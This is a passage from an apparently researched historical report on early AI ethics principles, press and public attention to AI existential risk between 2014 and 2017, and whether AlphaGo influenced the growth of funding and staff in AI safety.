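IEEE had a clearer route from principles to practice than the Partnership, because engineers already used its standards. By the time of the draft, it had approved projects to write three new standards, covering ethical concerns during design, transparency and data privacy. A second version of the guide followed in December 2017, with more than 250 contributors and over 100 recommendations, according to Explore AI Ethics' *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017). IEEE published a full edition in 2019 and had finished all three standards,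 which are voluntary for companies, by 2022.

### How Asilomar reached 90%

The organisers of the Asilomar conference wanted to find out whether people in AI agreed about anything important. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they went about it:

1. They read existing reports on AI, collected the opinions in them and boiled these down to a list of principles.
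2. They surveyed the people they had invited and revised the list substantially.
3. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles. They added some and often wrote several competing versions of the same one.
4. Everyone then voted on every version, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% supported.

The final list has twenty-three principles: five about research, thirteen about ethics and values, and five about "longer-term issues". Of the thirteen, two are about privacy, two are about finding out why a system did what it did, two are about sharing the benefits of AI, and one opposes an arms race in autonomous weapons. Jobs are mentioned only in a question about how to automate work while "maintaining people's resources and purpose". None of the principles mentions bias or discrimination, which is surprising because "Machine Bias" had been published less than a year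 earlier.

The long-term principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are much bolder than the 2015 open letter. They state that people must plan for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact, that systems that improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures", and that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity, not one state or organisation. Other principles in the list cover value alignment and avoiding careless races between developers, so between a fifth and a third of the list is about advanced AI, a much larger share than in the other two efforts.

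AlphaGo could have contributed to this change of tone. One principle advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", and AlphaGo had just beaten a widely quoted forecast by years, which would be a good reason for such caution. But none of the nine signatories whose comments the Future of Life Institute published mentioned Go. The institute had already discussed superintelligence privately in Puerto Rico, so by 2017 it may simply have been readier to discuss it publicly.

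A 90% vote should also be interpreted with care, because the institute chose the attendees. Bill Hibbard, a researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico conference but wasn't invited to Asilomar, complained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the principles didn't require developers to reveal what an advanced system was for. He and two colleagues had argued for such a rule in 2016, and he thought they could have made the case for it at Asilomar.

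People who signed the principles didn't always agree about why they mattered. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but was bothered by the principle about upper limits because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He called that "a distraction" and was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher, liked the same principle because people in his field plan for the worst case. The list eventually collected 5,720 signatures. When it had about 3,500, roughly a third were from AI and robotics researchers.

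### Were the principles a way to avoid laws?

Some people were suspicious of the companies from the start. When news of their talks came out, *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* (2016), a post on the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's blog mathbabe, objected that outsiders couldn't see how the companies defined benefit and harm, or whom they counted as harmed.

There was good reason for suspicion. A Stanford report published the same day as the newspaper story, from a project Horvitz funded, said that attempts to regulate AI in general "would be misguided" because the risks vary so much between uses. Peter Stone, who helped write it, insisted that he and his colleagues weren't against all regulation. Horvitz also told Xconomy that the Partnership's research might help regulators identify which uses of AI needed rules. Still, none of the three efforts had a way to punish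 anyone for ignoring its principles.

Defenders replied that the companies had at least begun to talk to outsiders. Hager (2016), in *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, welcomed a lasting link between industry and academic computer scientists, who got only about 10% of their research money from companies. Horvitz contributed to this article, so it isn't independent. Rossi told Quartz that the work mattered more than the companies' rivalry.

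The Partnership grew beyond its founders. By 2024 it had 128 partners in 16 countries, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 24* (2025). Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley among them. The Partnership's results include a database of over 1,000 AI failures and a code of practice for synthetic media, according to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*. In 2023 it issued guidance on releasing large models safely. If the founders hoped to prevent laws, they failed in Europe, where the Partnership later helped to draft the code of practice for applying the European Union's AI Act.

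The Partnership now accepts part of its critics' argument. In July 2026 it announced a public tracker of what organisations are doing about responsible AI and an annual report on whether those efforts work, because commitments need "evidence that they're being kept".

A resolution introduced in California's legislature in 2023 reprinted all of the Asilomar principles (LegiScan). But the institute behind them no longer relies on voluntary agreement. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, said in February 2026 that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to act.

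The companies are trying self-regulation again. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and can fine them or ban them from the business. Google and OpenAI already belong to the Partnership on AI, so they presumably want something it can't provide.

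## What drew press and public attention to AI risk from 2014 to 2017?

The idea that AI might wipe out humanity became a regular news story in late 2014, more than a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Journalists mostly got it from the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who were all famous for other things. AlphaGo later made many people curious about AI, especially in East Asia, but there is much less evidence that it made them worry about extinction.

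### Interest in AI and fear of it

Researchers have tried to measure public attention through surveys and by counting newspaper articles, web searches and social media posts. Counts can easily combine interest in AI with interest in its dangers. Someone who searched for "artificial intelligence" in March 2016 might have been frightened of AI or just curious about how a computer plays Go.

Studies of alarming coverage also tend to report it as a share of all articles about AI, and that share can fall while the number of alarming articles rises. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles on AI one year, 10 of which mention extinction, and 300 the next year, 15 of which do. The number that mention extinction rises by 50%, but their share falls from 10% to 5%.

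General coverage of AI certainly grew. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found 2,485 articles that mentioned AI in five newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, most of them in the New York Times. They read a sample of 399, taking more from the years with more coverage, so the size of each year's sample shows roughly how fast coverage grew. Their percentages imply these figures:

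| Year | Articles in the sample | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | |
| 2014 | 10 | 1.3 times |
| 2015 | 24 | 2.4 times |
| 2016 | 67 | 2.8 times |
| 2017 | 123 | 1.8 times |

Coverage nearly tripled in 2016, the year of the Seoul match, but it had already more than doubled in 2015, so growth sped up only slightly, if at all. The samples are small, and newspapers had other reasons to write about AI in 2016, including Microsoft's chatbot and the fatal Tesla crash.

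Business was the main topic of about a third of the articles in the sample, and threats from AI were the main topic of 34, or 9%. Journalists were fairly specific about risks such as lost jobs and invasions of privacy, but vague about threats to human existence. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a smaller University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable channel, found that most stories were positive. The two most common ways of presenting AI were as social progress and as science running out of control.

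### Where AlphaGo did make a difference

The best evidence that the match itself drew attention comes from web searches. AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia’s “Sputnik Moment”?* compared countries where "AlphaGo" was a common search on Google with countries where it wasn't. Searches for AI jumped in March 2016 only in the first group. If general progress in deep learning had caused the jump, searches should have jumped in both groups.

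Four of the five places with the most search interest in AI were in East Asia, where Go is popular and has a long history. The Google data leave out China, where few people use Google, and measure the relative popularity of searches, not their number. They also don't show whether the people searching were worried. Most of the new organisations concerned with AI risk were in the United States and Britain, outside the region where AlphaGo had this effect.

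### The warnings of 2014

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. They found that existential risk became the most common association after the last quarter of 2014, and that this came from public statements by experts. They contrast these statements with actual disasters, not with technical achievements, so their explanation doesn't rule out a role for deep learning. But the change came too early for AlphaGo to have caused it.

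The statements had begun on 1 May 2014, when Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "potentially our worst mistake in history". According to the University of Nottingham, the Hollywood film *Transcendence* prompted the article. It listed self-driving cars and a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* among recent landmarks. The transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016) shows that Hawking used almost the same sentence at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre, with Go in place of the quiz show.

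The most quoted warnings came in the quarter that Neri and Cozman identify. On 24 October 2014 Musk told an MIT audience that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", according to Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype*. His November comment on Edge named DeepMind, so deep learning probably contributed to at least one of these warnings. In early December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

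The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the subject and gave three reasons: Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates soon agreed with Musk, saying in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he didn't "understand why some people are not concerned", according to Sophos' *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* (2015). The January 2015 open letter was also out by then, but it contained no alarming lines for journalists to quote.

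### Did the fear peak before AlphaGo?

Newspaper archives go back further than Twitter. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They found about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to label each one for relevance, optimism, and particular hopes and fears.

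AI coverage began to rise sharply in late 2009. In most years there were two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and used it to look for the same fear in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. They found a similar increase in those posts, all of which predate the *Nature* paper on AlphaGo.

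The newspaper figures are less reliable than they look. The fear of losing control came up only 231 times in thirty years, and a paragraph counted if just one of its three labelers marked that fear. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule for another fear, military uses of AI, about one in five labels was wrong.

The study also listed the subjects that the newspaper most often linked to AI in each period. Chess stood out in the late 1990s, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, so a famous match can change what people associate with AI. For 2010 to 2015, the list included driverless vehicles and "doomsday". The study ended too soon after AlphaGo's match in Seoul to show whether Go later became linked to AI in the same way.

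A larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. About 125,000 of them mentioned AI. The study counted how many of these used any of four familiar storylines, one of which it called "Killer Robots". An article fell under "Killer Robots" if it contained a phrase such as "existential risk", "threat to humanity" or "autonomous weapons".

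The share of AI articles with this storyline peaked in 2015 and was lower in 2016. If AlphaGo had been the main thing drawing journalists to AI risk, the peak should have come a year later. This inference is uncertain, partly because total coverage grew so much in 2016 that the number of such articles could have increased even as their share fell. The storyline also covers two different worries, and an article about military drones could fit it without mentioning extinction. Imbrie and colleagues note that campaigners against autonomous weapons were especially active in 2015. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on that subject in July.

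Several films about dangerous machines also came out in 2015, including *Ex Machina*, *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Terminator Genisys*. Yearly figures can't separate the effect of the films from that of the letters or the celebrities. But the "Killer Robots" articles mentioned Musk more often than anyone else, which suggests that journalists were following him at least as much as the films.

### A survey in the middle of the match

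On 11 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol lost his first game, the press reported a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 people for the British Science Association. According to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016), 36% of respondents thought AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) adds that 60% expected robots and AI to lead to fewer jobs within ten years.

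AlphaGo is unlikely to explain these figures. Questioning 2,000 people and preparing the results takes time, so most of the answers probably came before the first game. Some respondents may still have heard about AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, which had been public since January.

Even a survey taken a week later couldn't have shown that the match frightened anyone, because it would have measured fear only after the match. To measure a change in fear, a pollster would have to ask similar people the same question before and after, and preferably compare them with people who hadn't heard of the match.

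YouGov's *Young people most worried about A.I. apocalypse* (2014) reports a poll of Americans about Hawking's prediction, taken shortly after he made it. *UK Taxpayers Fear Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2015) reports a British survey by Sky News.

| Published | Country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | United States | 27% said AI probably would lead to the end of humanity, and 50% said it probably would not |
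| September 2015 | Britain | Almost half feared that robots could one day wipe out humanity |
| March 2016 | Britain | 36% thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival |

The two British surveys probably got different results because they asked different questions, not because people became less afraid while AlphaGo was becoming famous. "Could one day wipe out" is easier to agree with than "poses a threat", and "robots" may bring different pictures to mind from "AI". Robohub made similar comparisons with earlier European surveys, but called them "very rough" and complained that the association hadn't linked to the full results.

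YouGov later put the same question to Britons repeatedly, and its *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden rise in the number who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, in the year that ChatGPT captured public attention. Similar evidence could have settled whether AlphaGo also raised public concern, but the series had been running for only six years, so it started too late.

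The polls do show that fear of AI was already common. In a December 2014 YouGov poll, more than a quarter of Americans said AI would probably end the human race, including 38% of those under 30.

### Did attention lead to institutions?

Some of the early publicity came from institutions that already existed. When the *Independent* article appeared in May 2014, three of its four authors were on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as Moss (2014) noted when announcing it. Fast and Horvitz don't know why AI coverage rose from 2009, but they point out that the rise followed a front-page story about the AAAI panel that Horvitz had co-chaired. Institutions also featured in later coverage, as when Business Insider's article on the 2016 survey mentioned Cambridge's new £10 million centre alongside Hawking's warning and DeepMind's success at Go.

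Publicity had more influence on governments than on the people who founded laboratories and research centres. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traced how famous scientists and entrepreneurs with "questionable" knowledge of AI shaped the view of it as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Obama and the British MPs both mentioned Musk when they discussed the subject. The Partnership on AI is a clearer case of public fear helping to create an institution, since its founders wanted to calm that fear.

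For funders, publicity could even count against giving, since it had made Karnofsky wonder in early 2015 whether the cause still needed Open Philanthropy.

### The complaint about scare stories

Many people in AI thought the coverage did harm. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained about news stories on long-term risk and argued that experts didn't share the fear. He blamed *Superintelligence*, then two years old, although AlphaGo had been in the news much more recently. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, said the book had an impact because of its clear explanation, which Etzioni had ignored.

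Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, describes how researchers who worked on older, rule-based methods remembered the "AI winters", when disappointed funders had withdrawn their money. This gave them a practical reason to dislike exaggeration, and they often criticised talk of existential risk. Even so, Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared Twitter posts about AI and found that experts were somewhat less positive than ordinary users, though both groups were positive overall.

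People who took the risk seriously also complained that journalists were quoting the wrong people. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, objected that the media "relentlessly" focused on Musk, Hawking and Gates, and directed readers to a list of prominent AI researchers who were also concerned.

A week after the Seoul match, the institute published *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) on its website, which said that AI researchers weren't worried about the program soon leading to humanity's destruction. Conn quoted the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who thought that stirring up fear about the future distracted people from present problems such as bias and security.

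The experts Conn interviewed were still impressed. Krakovna thought general AI might need fewer breakthroughs than people had believed. Russell was struck partly because he saw nothing "radically new" in AlphaGo's design, which meant that familiar techniques "may be more powerful than we thought". He also said he was glad that AlphaGo had not won 5-0.

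## Would the money and people have come without AlphaGo?

Organisations working on AI risk spent roughly $1.75 million in 2014 and $6.6 million in 2016. One explanation is that events such as AlphaGo's victories worried people, which led to more funding. Another is that enough people were already worried, and the field grew once donors and organisers took it up. If the second explanation is right, most of the growth would have happened without AlphaGo.

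### Two theories of growth

Sociologists have had a similar argument about protest movements. The older view, which AcaWiki's *Resource mobilization and social movements* calls the "grievance" perspective, is that a movement's success depends largely on how many people a problem angers. In 1977 McCarthy and Zald argued in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* that a society always has enough discontent to support a movement, provided that the movement is well organised and has the backing of some established group. Discontent therefore can't explain why one movement succeeds and another doesn't. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, their approach, resource mobilisation theory, has two main versions. In one, wealthy or powerful outsiders supply the money and leadership, and in the other, the movement's own members supply most of what it needs.

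The political scientist John Kingdon gave events a larger role in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He thought that problems, proposals and politics usually develop separately, so people with a favourite proposal may wait years for anyone to want it. A crisis or a change of government can then briefly open a "policy window", when officials care about a problem and will consider a ready-made solution.

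If the growth of AI risk work depended on resources, spending should have risen after large gifts, with a delay for hiring. If AlphaGo created an opportunity, many new institutions should have appeared in the months after January or March 2016, often based on plans that had previously stalled. South Korea fits the second pattern quite well, since its research institute was already in preparation when the president announced the money.

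The two theories overlap because organised people with a plan are necessary in both. But Kingdon was writing about governments, where a proposal needs the attention of many people at once. A private donor can approve one at any time. Some windows also open for reasons unrelated to the problem. The Leverhulme Trust's competition opened a window for Cambridge's organisers that didn't depend on an AI winning a match.

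### What the field spent

In February 2017 AI Impacts published estimates by Sebastian Farquhar, a researcher in the effective altruism movement. He counted organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and tried to date the money by when the work took place. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Kind of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
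|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **10.5** |
| **Growth on the year before** | | **87%** | **100%** | **60%** |

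(The rows for 2017 add up to only about $9.1 million. The total also includes a guess of $1 million for an organisation that taught rationality, which explains most of the gap.)

Spending grew slightly faster in 2016 than in 2015, but this gives little support to the idea that AlphaGo caused the growth, because much of the $3.28 million increase came from projects that the Future of Life Institute chose in July 2015, before the Seoul match. Farquhar assumed that the winners of the institute's 2015 competition spent none of their money that year, 37% of it in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because university grants take months to turn into research. His figures for individual projects imply that the competition accounts for about $2.1 million of the 2016 increase, or nearly two-thirds. Without that money, spending would have grown by about 35% in 2016, much more slowly than the year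 before.

The competition paid for almost all of the university research in the table. Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley contributed only about $50,000 to the 2016 total because it had barely started.

If AlphaGo had frightened many small donors, some of them would presumably have given money to MIRI, which relied on donations from the public. But MIRI's main budget rose from $0.95 million to $1.65 million in 2015, and then only to $1.75 million in 2016.

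### How far to trust the figures

Companies accounted for $0.9 million, most of the remaining increase. AlphaGo is most likely to have affected company spending, which is also where Farquhar relied most on guesswork. He estimated from conversations how much time people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain spent on safety, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

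If the true cost was half the assumed figure, total spending would have grown by 67% in 2015 and 97% in 2016, which looks like a clear acceleration. If it was twice the assumed figure, spending would have grown by 127% in 2015 and 105% in 2016, which looks like a slowdown. So nobody can tell from this series whether growth sped up in the year of AlphaGo, though the series does rule out a break large enough to appear under any reasonable assumption.

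The sums are also tiny, and MIRI alone accounted for nearly half of the increase in 2015. A researcher who left a thinly funded non-profit for OpenAI might cost about ten times as much in Farquhar's model while doing much the same work, so growth in spending overstates growth in research.

Farquhar's definition is also narrow. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, found that work on AI safety covers a wide range of risks and isn't mainly about extinction. If AlphaGo prompted a computer scientist to study how to verify that software behaves as intended, Farquhar would have left that project out unless the scientist saw it as part of AI safety. He also counted only the safety researchers at OpenAI, which leaves out most of the laboratory's budget. The narrow definition suits a question about institutions concerned with existential risk, but it could miss a broader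 effect.

The biggest gap in the spending data is after 2016. AlphaGo might have persuaded donors in the spring of 2016 whose money didn't pay for work until 2017 or 2018. Farquhar called his figure for 2017 "a very loose guess". He made it before Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, and it left out Yoshua Bengio's planned centre and the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants. Nobody seems to have replaced it with a comparable estimate of what the field actually spent.

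Predictions from the time offer some evidence. On 12 May 2016, two months after the Seoul match, Gaensbauer (2016) estimated in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* that AI safety could probably use another $10 million to $25 million that year. He predicted that funding would keep rising, perhaps dramatically, because of Open Philanthropy's new priority, the White House workshops, and heavy corporate investment in AI, including Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. He did not mention AlphaGo, though it would have easily fit his argument.

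Gaensbauer also described the concern of Topher Hallquist, a blogger who published his reasons for his 2015 donations. Hallquist had become cautious about giving to this cause because Musk's $10 million made it harder to find work that still needed funding, which suggests that large gifts can discourage other donors as well as attract them. Gaensbauer thought that the Future of Life Institute could easily have given away more than twice as much in 2015. A reader disagreed, saying that Open Philanthropy had covered the gap and would have given more if it had seen more projects worth funding. If the reader was right, the field was already short of good proposals before AlphaGo, and newly alarmed donors wouldn't have helped much.

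### A few donors and a few organisers

Apart from what companies spent on their own staff, most of the new money came from four sources: Musk, Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, and the Leverhulme Trust. They had different reasons for giving, but often paid for the same things. Open Philanthropy, for example, added money to Musk's competition and funded the Berkeley centre, whose other funders were the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

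The organisers overlapped even more.

| Person | Before AlphaGo played Fan Hui | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Ran the Future of Humanity Institute, spoke in Puerto Rico | Led the Leverhulme Centre's Oxford branch |
| Stuart Russell | Helped to organise Puerto Rico, won a grant in the 2015 competition | Led the Berkeley centre and the Leverhulme branch there |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Worked at the Oxford institute, then ran Cambridge's first centre | Helped to launch the Leverhulme Centre |
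| Bart Selman | Co-chaired the AAAI panel, helped to organise Puerto Rico | Joined the Berkeley centre |
| Eric Horvitz | Co-chaired the AAAI panel, helped to organise Puerto Rico | Co-chaired the Partnership on AI |
| Dario Amodei | Reviewed applications to the 2015 competition, attended OpenAI's planning dinner | Advised Open Philanthropy on timing, led OpenAI's safety team |

I. J. Good's argument had been in print for half a century by then, so people already had reasons to worry. The change was that people who could run a centre, judge a grant application or give a keynote now knew each other and some very rich people. This is roughly what resource mobilisation theory predicts.

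The table is selective, since it leaves out anyone who first got involved in 2016 and helped only one institution. Nor does the small number of donors rule out an effect from AlphaGo. In a field with a budget of $3 million, changing one billionaire's mind could matter more than changing the minds of a million newspaper readers. The supply-side explanation therefore depends on what persuaded those particular donors. It is fairly clear from the dates that all four had committed money to the cause before the public heard of AlphaGo.

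### Where the staff came from

Many of the field's researchers and advisers, and its most important foundation, came from effective altruism. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on about 60 interviews with people connected to effective altruism, existential-risk research and transhumanism. Many of the movement's organisations began by working on global poverty and only later shifted towards AI. One researcher in Oxford recalled that the movement had at first focused on areas like global health, where charities could be ranked by their cost per life saved. Once people also counted the enormous number of lives that might exist in the future, malaria nets began to look like a smaller opportunity.

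That argument doesn't depend on what AI can currently do. A graduate student in computer science told Taillandier and colleagues that he had at first rejected the case for AI safety because it seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. "What convinced me to work on AI safety was thinking more about population ethics," he said. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that asks how to value the lives of possible future people. A Go match probably wouldn't have made much difference to him.

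A computer science professor in the same study was sympathetic to AI safety but didn't work on it. He said that if he did, he would stop getting funding and couldn't support as many students. Someone like him was already concerned but needed a grant to do the work.

Surveys of effective altruists show gradual change. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Cause Prioritization* reports that the average priority they gave to AI risk had increased since 2015, while the priority of global poverty had steadily fallen. *EA Survey 2024* found that concern about AI continued to rise in later years. Nobody ran the survey in 2016, so the results can't separate the effect of the Seoul match from that of other events between the surveys before and after it. The averages can also change because people join or leave the movement, even if nobody changes their mind.

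Recent academic work on AI safety mostly emphasises the field's social networks. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community sustains itself through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and ends up at a technology company. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites their observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and warns that members of such a close network may come to think alike. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on its development.

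These studies set out to describe or criticise a community and didn't test what caused it to grow. They also concentrate on the people most likely to give philosophical reasons. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suggests instead that AI safety and AI ethics became formal fields from the mid-2010s because organisations were starting to use AI in practice. That explanation fits the Partnership on AI, whose founders worried about biased and opaque software, but it fits MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute badly, because they worried about machines that didn't exist.

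### Could AlphaGo have changed people's careers?

The main weakness of the supply-side explanation is that the supply of people depends partly on what AI can do. AI researcher David Krueger writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that he took an online course by Geoffrey Hinton in late 2012, soon after AlexNet's success. He had thought human-like AI was probably a century away, but now it looked more like a couple of decades. "In an afternoon", he went from not knowing which subject to study to knowing he had to join a deep-learning group. He was already inclined to worry about AI replacing people, and AlexNet's success made the worry urgent.

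AlphaGo could have had the same effect on someone else that AlexNet had on Krueger, and far more people heard about AlphaGo. Russell had a particular reason to be struck by its win, because the Future of Life Institute reported that he had hoped Go would force researchers to find a way of breaking a problem into parts, as a machine would need to do in the real world. Since AlphaGo won without such a method, a student could reasonably have concluded that there was less left to invent than people thought, and less time to make AI safe.

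But first-hand accounts of AlphaGo changing someone's career in this way are hard to find. Even Krueger's story is only partly about deep learning. When he told other students in Montreal around 2013 that a superhuman AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy. By his account, the conversation picked up after *Superintelligence* came out, when he and Bengio argued about it in an email thread with 66 replies.

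The best survey comes from late 2020, when Open Philanthropy questioned about 200 people who were working on the long-term future or interested in doing so. Eli Rose, who ran it, thinks most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018, a period that includes AlphaGo. On a question about the few largest influences on each person, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and local groups and online forums 10%. The careers service 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the influences that did well on every measure Rose used. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which reached about ten times as many people, also found personal contacts and 80,000 Hours among the most common answers.

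This is weaker evidence against AlphaGo's influence than it seems. The percentages cover only organisations, people, writing and meeting places, so a Go program had no category to appear in. Respondents could name anything in an earlier, open-ended question, and they listed 867 important factors. Open Philanthropy sorted only about 38% of these into its categories, and any mention of AlphaGo would be among the rest, which ranged from medical school to "my mom". The question was also about what had helped people do more good, which isn't quite the same as what first made them care about AI. Open Philanthropy and its advisers chose whom to invite, so they mostly reached people their own network already knew.

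A student inspired by the Seoul match in March 2016 could have started a doctorate that autumn at the earliest, too late to have founded any of the institutions of 2015 and 2016 but early enough to have helped staff them later. The new centres needed people, and Farquhar warned that slow hiring might hold back the field's spending in 2017. He hoped that researchers trained on the 2015 grants would fill some of the posts. AlphaGo may have made those posts easier to fill, but no data exist to show whether it did.

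### Could it have kept the donors interested?

The evidence is a little better that AlphaGo helped keep the interest of donors who had already decided to give. The main example is Musk's anxious emails of February 2016. He had worried about DeepMind from the start, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) also concluded from the correspondence, but AlphaGo may still have helped sustain that worry.

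Musk did respond to victories in games. On 11 August 2017, the night OpenAI won at Dota 2, he wrote to his co-founders, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The next step was to turn OpenAI into a company that could raise far more money, which they had been discussing for weeks. So the win affected when Musk acted more than what he wanted to do, as events do in Kingdon's theory. If winning a restricted version of a video game could have that effect on him, a famous victory by DeepMind, the rival he feared most, probably had some effect too.

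AlphaGo also came up when OpenAI was deciding how much hardware to buy. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo. He also gave estimates of what Google and Facebook had, and proposed that OpenAI expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible.
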